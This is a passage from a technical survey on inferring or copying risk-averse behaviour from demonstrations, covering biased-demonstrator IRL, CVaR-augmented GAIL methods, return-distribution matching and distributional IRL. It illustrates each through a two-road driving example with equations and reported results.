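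*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a common error, assuming the wrong $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model, only rescales the inferred reward and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The same error can matter in risk-sensitive methods. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, the rewards are known, so rescaling them cannot compensate for a wrong $\beta$, which distorts the inferred loss weight instead.

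### When a known bias helps

A learner that models a demonstrator's bias accurately may learn more about the reward than it would from a rational demonstrator. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated demonstrators with various biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. They measured how much probability a learner gave to the true reward after watching the demonstrations. When the learner knew the bias exactly, almost every kind of bias had some setting that revealed the reward better than rational behaviour did.

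The exception was the bias inspired by prospect theory, which compresses large rewards and multiplies losses by a constant. The likely reason is that, in Chan and her co-authors' formula, this demonstrator is a rational one with transformed rewards, so there is no reason for her behaviour to vary more with the true reward than a rational demonstrator's does. In the longest demonstrations, the most informative bias was optimism, which inflates the probability of good outcomes and so resembles risk-seeking more than risk aversion.

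How much a learner can infer about the reward depends on whether changing the reward changes the behaviour. In a simulated merging task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same regardless of how much they cared about speed, so the learner learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them gave the learner about half of the missing information.

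Risk aversion can make a demonstrator's choices more or less informative. Suppose a learner knows that a crash costs the driver either 40 or 60, and the detour again costs 10. A risk-neutral driver goes direct in both cases, so her choice reveals nothing. A driver known to use CVaR at level 0.5 assigns the direct road a risk of 8 or 12, so she takes the detour only if a crash costs 60, and her choice reveals the cost. If the possible costs were 90 and 110, the risk-neutral driver's choice would reveal the cost, but the CVaR driver's would not, because she would take the detour in both cases.

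These benefits disappear if the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator. When Chan, Critch and Dragan's learner assumed that demonstrators with other biases were Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a small reward nearby because she does not see the larger one further away. The learner concludes that the two rewards are almost equal.

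A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. The two-road example gives a similar result. A learner that sees the driver switch at 12 and wrongly assumes a CVaR level of 0.4 infers a crash cost of 48, much closer to the true 60 than the risk-neutral answer of 120. However, all the demonstrators in these tests were simulated, and real people may combine several biases.

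### Treating caution as a limited mistake

A learner could also assume only that the demonstrator is not too far from optimal, without modelling their risk attitude. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for groups of imperfect demonstrators. Each person has a specified bound $\epsilon$ on how much expected reward their behaviour gives up. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every person stays within their own bound.

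On the two roads, the cautious driver pays 10 where the direct road costs 6 on average, so she gives up 4. With $\epsilon = 4$, and leaving aside the scaling that Kim and colleagues apply to rewards, a crash cost $c$ survives if

$$10 - 0.1\,c \le 4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge 60.$$

The set now contains the true cost, which it did not when the learner treated the first driver as optimal. A second driver with the same costs can narrow the set. If this driver is risk-neutral and takes the direct road when the detour costs only 7, then $c$ is at most 70. With any cost from 60 to 70, the learner correctly predicts that the first driver goes direct when the crash probability is 0.9 and the detour costs 70.

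The bound is hard to declare correctly. At $\epsilon = 3$, the first driver's choice would imply a crash cost of at least 70, which excludes the true cost. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared bounds never exclude the truth, but knowing that she gives up exactly 4 requires already knowing the crash cost. The bound also does not carry over to other roads. At CVaR level 0.5, she can give up as much as 6 on this road, and as much as 30 if the crash probability is 0.5.

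Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees for the rewards that are not ruled out. The first is useful if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal, so it offers little when everyone takes the detour. The second doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but it does require demonstrators whose behaviour rules out each seriously wrong reward, and declared bounds that are almost exact. They also construct examples where maximum-entropy methods remain wrong by a fixed amount while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to frequent behaviour even when it is not optimal, such as a cautious driver's detour.

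Even when the method works, a risk-neutral model that uses its estimate gets the cautious driver's route on the original road wrong, whereas the inflated cost got it right. With a crash cost between 60 and 70, the model predicts that she goes direct, but she takes the detour every morning. To get both the cost and the behaviour right, the learner has to include her risk attitude in the model.

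## Can risk-sensitive behaviour be copied without inferring the risk attitude?

A learner that only has to behave like the demonstrator can copy her actions without inferring her preferences, an approach called imitation learning. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, while more elaborate methods also check the consequences of the learner's own actions. Most imitation methods aim to match the demonstrator's average performance, which does not determine how often the learner's actions end in disaster.

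### Equal averages, unequal tails

The usual target is the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The expected total cost is the sum of the occupancy measure's entries, each multiplied by its cost. A copy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore has the same expected cost, whatever the costs are, so the learner does not need to know them. But the occupancy measure does not record which events happen in the same episode, and the tails of the total cost distribution depend on that.

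Suppose a driver makes two trips a day. On the first, she takes the direct road, which has a 10% chance of a crash costing 60. If she arrives safely, she takes it again, but after a crash she takes the detour, which costs 10. A copy that doesn't use the outcome of the first trip can match how often she takes the detour only by choosing it at random on 10% of second trips. The copy then has the same occupancy measure and average cost as the driver, 12.4 a day, but its total daily cost has a different distribution.

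| Cost of the day | Driver | Copy without memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 9% |
| 60 | 9% | 16.2% |
| 70 | 10% | 1% |
| 120 | 0% | 0.9% |

The copy crashes twice on almost one day in a hundred, which the driver never does. Its CVaR at level 0.01 is 115, against 70 for her. At level 0.1 its CVaR is slightly better than hers, 66.4 against 70, because it usually skips the detour after a crash. A learner that checked only the average and the worst 10% of days would therefore miss the problem.

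Small copying errors can do similar damage even when the demonstrator needs no memory. If she always takes the detour and the copy takes the direct route one day in twenty, its average cost falls from 10 to 9.8, but its CVaR at level 0.01 rises from 10 to 35. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues prove in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) that the gap in CVaR can be at least $1/\alpha$ times as large as the gap between the occupancy measures, so a good average match guarantees less when the outcomes that matter are rarer.

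### Early methods: adding CVaR to adversarial imitation

The first attempts to fix this built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains two neural networks against each other, the copy's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the copy's actions from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to produce actions that the discriminator can't tell apart from the demonstrator's. If the training succeeds completely, the copy's occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's.

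Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL's copies often had a heavier tail of costly runs than the demonstrators on simulated robots. They added a CVaR penalty to GAIL's loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; L_{\text{GAIL}}(\pi, D) + \lambda\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C_D^\pi\big),$$

where $C_D^\pi$ is the total cost of a run according to the discriminator $D$. The user has to choose both $\alpha$ and the weight $\lambda$. Santara and colleagues penalised the worst 10% of runs, which is $\alpha = 0.1$ (they write it as 0.9), and set $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.75 after a coarse search. The table gives the average true cost of the worst 10% of runs. Negative costs are rewards, so lower is better.

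| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on all five tasks. On three of them it also had lower tail risk than the demonstrator, which may be welcome in a surgical robot but means that RAIL did not copy the demonstrator's risk attitude. Santara and colleagues say that they reduce tail risk whatever the expert's risk preferences are. Their tail estimates are rough because they sampled 50 runs for each policy, so the worst tenth is only five runs.

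Lacotte and colleagues found more serious problems. They ran the same GAIL code and did not see the poor tails that Santara and colleagues had reported. They also note that these robot simulations are deterministic, so all the randomness came from the policies. And RAIL compares the copy's bad runs with the demonstrator's average behaviour, so it never uses the tail of the demonstrator's own results.

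Their alternative, risk-sensitive GAIL, uses both tails. The copy should have the lowest possible expected cost, provided that its CVaR is no worse than the demonstrator's:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi) \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E}),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The learner does not know the costs, so during training it looks for the cost function that makes the copy look worst beside the demonstrator, on a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, and then improves the copy on that function. The user again sets $\alpha$. Lacotte and colleagues used 0.3 throughout, with a weight on CVaR of 0.5 in two simple control tasks and 0.05 in two robot tasks. They added noise to all four so that there would be some risk to manage.

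The clearest results come from CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They are averages over ten training runs, written here as rewards, so higher is better.

| | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | 333 | 296 | 315 | 319 |
| Average of the worst 30% | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |

GAIL achieved 89% of the demonstrator's average reward but only 37% of her reward in bad runs, which risk-sensitive GAIL raised to 71%. Results on the other tasks were less convincing. No method came near the demonstrator at swinging up a pendulum, and on the two robots the confidence intervals of RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL overlapped on every measure. The robot demonstrators had also learned to maximise average reward in the noise-free version of the task, so they had no aversion to the added noise that a method could copy.

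This took 100 demonstrations per task, whereas GAIL's original tests used 1 to 20 on comparable tasks. Lacotte and colleagues explain that estimating a tail takes more data because only the bad runs give information about it.

### Matching the whole distribution

A single CVaR level is a narrow summary of how someone handles risk, as the driver with two trips shows. This is one of two objections that Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, raise against the adversarial methods. The other is that those methods produce policies without memory. They propose to match the demonstrator's entire distribution of returns:

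$$\min_\pi \; W\big(\eta^\pi, \eta^{\pi_E}\big), \qquad W(P,Q) = \int |F_P(x) - F_Q(x)|\, dx.$$

Here $\eta^\pi$ is the distribution of the total reward under policy $\pi$, and $F$ is a cumulative distribution function. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between the driver's distribution and her forgetful copy's is about 2.5, although the two have the same mean.

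If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the two means differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the CVaRs at any level $\alpha$ differ by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. The user no longer has to pick a level, but the guarantee is weak for very rare outcomes. With returns between 0 and 5, a distance of 0.04 allows the averages of the worst 1% of episodes to differ by as much as 4.

Matching the demonstrator's return distribution would be much harder under a stricter distance such as total variation, which treats returns of 99 and 100 as different regardless of how close they are. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can take a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With ten states and ten steps, 387 million demonstrations may not be enough, even if the learner knows the environment and the reward.

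The proof that memory is necessary uses a three-step game. The player first receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, then reaches the same state either way and can take or decline another reward of 1. The demonstrator takes it only if the first reward was 0, so her total is always 1. A policy that ignores the past takes the second reward with some fixed probability. Whatever that probability is, the policy's total is 1 only half the time and otherwise 0 or 2, which puts it at a distance of 0.5 from the demonstrator. She is an unusual case, because nobody with an increasing utility would decline a free reward, but the driver who becomes careful after a crash is a more ordinary example of the same problem.

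Copying a demonstrator can require memory even when risk attitude plays no part. In an example from *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a demonstrator on a line of 1,000 positions picks left or right at random and keeps going that way until she reaches an end. A memoryless copy picks again at every step, so it wanders back and forth and sometimes runs out of time.

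Storing the full history is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the copy only needs to track its total reward so far, as in planning with a utility over return. If it takes each action as often as the demonstrator does for each combination of state, step and running total, its return distribution matches hers exactly. In the driver's case, the running total is 0 or 60 after the first trip, which is enough to determine when the copy should take the detour. If the learner rounds rewards to a grid of width $\theta$ to save memory, the error is at most $H\theta$ for an episode of $H$ steps.

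The learner must know the reward to compute the running total, and without that total it cannot tell which histories count as equally good. Lazzati and Metelli also analyse the case where the reward is unknown and the copy must match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward at once. They prove that a manageable number of demonstrations contains enough information if the learner knows the transitions, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

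For a known reward they give two algorithms. RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the running total added to the state. It needs no knowledge of how the environment works. RS-KT needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution from the totals of her episodes, then uses a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest. To reach a distance of $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the numbers of demonstrations they need are at most about

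$$\underbrace{\frac{S H^6}{\epsilon^3}\Big(A + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}_{\text{RS-BC}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}_{\text{RS-KT}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and constants and some logarithms are left out. RS-KT's requirement does not depend on the size of the environment, because it uses only one number from each episode. For the same reason, it may reproduce her distribution through actions she would never take.

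The tests compared both algorithms with ordinary behavioural cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an imitation method that also uses the transition probabilities. Each test averaged results over 50 random environments. The table shows the distance from the demonstrator's return distribution after 10,000 demonstrations, in environments with two states, two actions and five steps.

| Test | RS-BC | RS-KT | Behavioural cloning | MIMIC-MD |
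| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator with memory, fine grid (0.05) | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Demonstrator with memory, coarse grid (0.5) | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Demonstrator without memory | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

When the demonstrator used memory, the memoryless methods stopped improving well before 10,000 demonstrations. When she did not, plain cloning was the best of the four methods, because the running total only split the data into smaller groups. A coarse grid made RS-KT perform worse than the methods it should beat.

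With 300 states, RS-BC hardly learned anything, and its error was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT at that size because the linear program was too slow. They measured only the error of its first step, which estimates the return distribution. That error was 0.008, and the full algorithm's error is at most about twice that. All the demonstrators followed randomly generated policies, so the tests show that the algorithms can copy an arbitrary distribution of returns. Nobody has yet tried them on people or on a risk-averse demonstrator.

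### A random reward and a fixed risk measure

Distributional IRL, the method of Wu and colleagues, infers random rewards from the demonstrations, but it takes the risk attitude as given.

The method compares returns by first-order stochastic dominance. One random return dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall below it. Everyone with a non-decreasing utility then likes it at least as much, whatever their attitude to risk. The learner looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's return $Z^E$ dominates the return $Z^\pi$ of the learner's own policy, and penalises violations:

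$$\int_0^1 \Big[F^{-1}_{Z^\pi}(v) - F^{-1}_{Z^E}(v)\Big]_+ dv.$$

$F^{-1}(v)$ is the return at quantile $v$, and the subscript plus means negative values count as zero. This loss does not let a shortfall at one quantile cancel an excess at another, as a loss based on averages would. The learner treats rewards with small violations as more probable and combines this with a prior over rewards.

A cautious choice does not usually dominate a bold one. Suppose the learner has the true costs, but its policy takes the direct road while the demonstrator takes the detour. The direct road's return is higher by 10 in the best 90% of cases, so the violation is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The crashes in the remaining 10% do not reduce it. With the true costs, the violation is zero only if the learner's policy also takes the detour, because the two distributions are then identical.

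The policy step decides whether that happens. Ideally, the policy would also focus on the quantiles where dominance fails. Wu and colleagues found that objective intractable and replaced it with a distortion risk measure, a weighted average of the quantiles, plus a bonus for random choices:

$$\max_\pi \; \int_0^1 F^{-1}_{Z^\pi}(v)\, d\tilde\xi(v) + \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The researcher fixes the weighting $\tilde\xi$ in advance, by default as CVaR at level 0.05, rather than fitting it to the demonstrator. With this weighting, the policy takes the detour under the true costs. With a risk-neutral weighting, it would take the direct road, and the learner would have to distort the costs to explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

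The synthetic test was a grid of 25 squares with two goals. One gave a reliable reward, and the other gave a random reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method recovered both goals and the high variance of the second from these demonstrations. Bayesian IRL, which learns from average returns, missed the variance and inferred a high reward in a corner that had none.

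This recovery depends on the assumed level of caution. If rewards are normally distributed, CVaR at level 0.05 is the mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations, so the random goal is worth about −1.06 to the agent. A learner that assumed a level of 0.5 could give the goal the same value either by keeping the mean and raising the standard deviation to about 2.6, or by keeping the variance and lowering the mean. The agent's avoidance of the goal is not enough to determine which of these reward distributions is right.

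Wu and colleagues also used recordings of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. They divided the behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and treated each change between types as a choice. They then compared the inferred rewards with dopamine levels measured in the mice's brains at the same time. The best version of the method, which allowed skewed rewards, reached a correlation of about 0.3 between average reward and average dopamine. It also matched the spread of the dopamine signal better than Bayesian IRL did. This is some evidence about reward, though a correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the variation unexplained. It is not evidence about the mice's attitude to risk, because the method assumed that attitude.

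The robot tests had rare penalties. The simulated cheetah, for instance, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step when it ran too fast. The demonstrators had learned to maximise CVaR, and each learner saw ten of their runs.

| Average return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
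| ValueDICE (risk-neutral) | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |

These are averages, so they do not show whether the method copied the tails of the return distribution. For the cheetah, Wu and colleagues also compared the full distributions, and their method's returns followed the demonstrator's closely at all quantiles. In a variant of that task with skewed random rewards, replacing the dominance loss with a comparison of means cut performance from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the worst version they tried.

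Wu and colleagues also varied the risk measure. The cheetah's return was about 3,500 with CVaR at level 0.05, 3,384 at level 0.5 and 2,851 at level 0.9, which is nearly risk-neutral. With a strongly risk-seeking measure, it fell to 445. They conclude that the exact choice matters little as long as it is not too far from the demonstrator's real preference. This is reassuring for someone who already knows roughly how cautious the demonstrator is. They leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

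### Taking a copy to a new road

Copying avoids several problems that make inference hard. Anna and Beth behave identically on the direct road, although Beth is more cautious but also more optimistic about crashes, so a learner that copies either of them doesn't need to tell them apart. It also doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards or have a theory about which choices are mistakes. Lazzati and Metelli note that their earlier method for learning utilities performs poorly at imitation when all the demonstrations come from one environment. Matching returns works well in that case because the copy is meant to act in the same environment.

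Copying can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the cost of the detour rises from 10 to 15. The driver with a CVaR level of 0.5 switches to the direct road, whose CVaR at that level is 12. A policy cloned from her earlier trips, all of which used the detour, keeps taking it. A learner that matches her old return distribution also stays on the detour. Her cost used to be 10 every day, and the detour's new cost of 15 every day is at a distance of 5 from that, while the direct road is at a distance of 14.

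The target fails even when the change is purely an improvement. If a new road opens that always costs 5, she takes it, as would anyone else. A learner that matches distributions sticks with a cost of exactly 10, because the Wasserstein distance penalises a better outcome as much as a worse one. Lacotte and colleagues' constraint avoids this problem because it only requires the copy's tail to be no worse than hers.

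An observer who had found her level by varying the price of the detour would predict both changes correctly. One who had only watched her pay 10 every morning would know only that her level was below 0.6. That is enough to predict that she takes the new road, but not what she does when the detour costs 15. Distributional IRL falls between the two. The rewards it infers can be reused on a new road, but its predictions there depend on the risk measure the researcher chose. The researcher could try several risk measures and keep the one that best predicts held-out choices, but that would be inferring the risk attitude.
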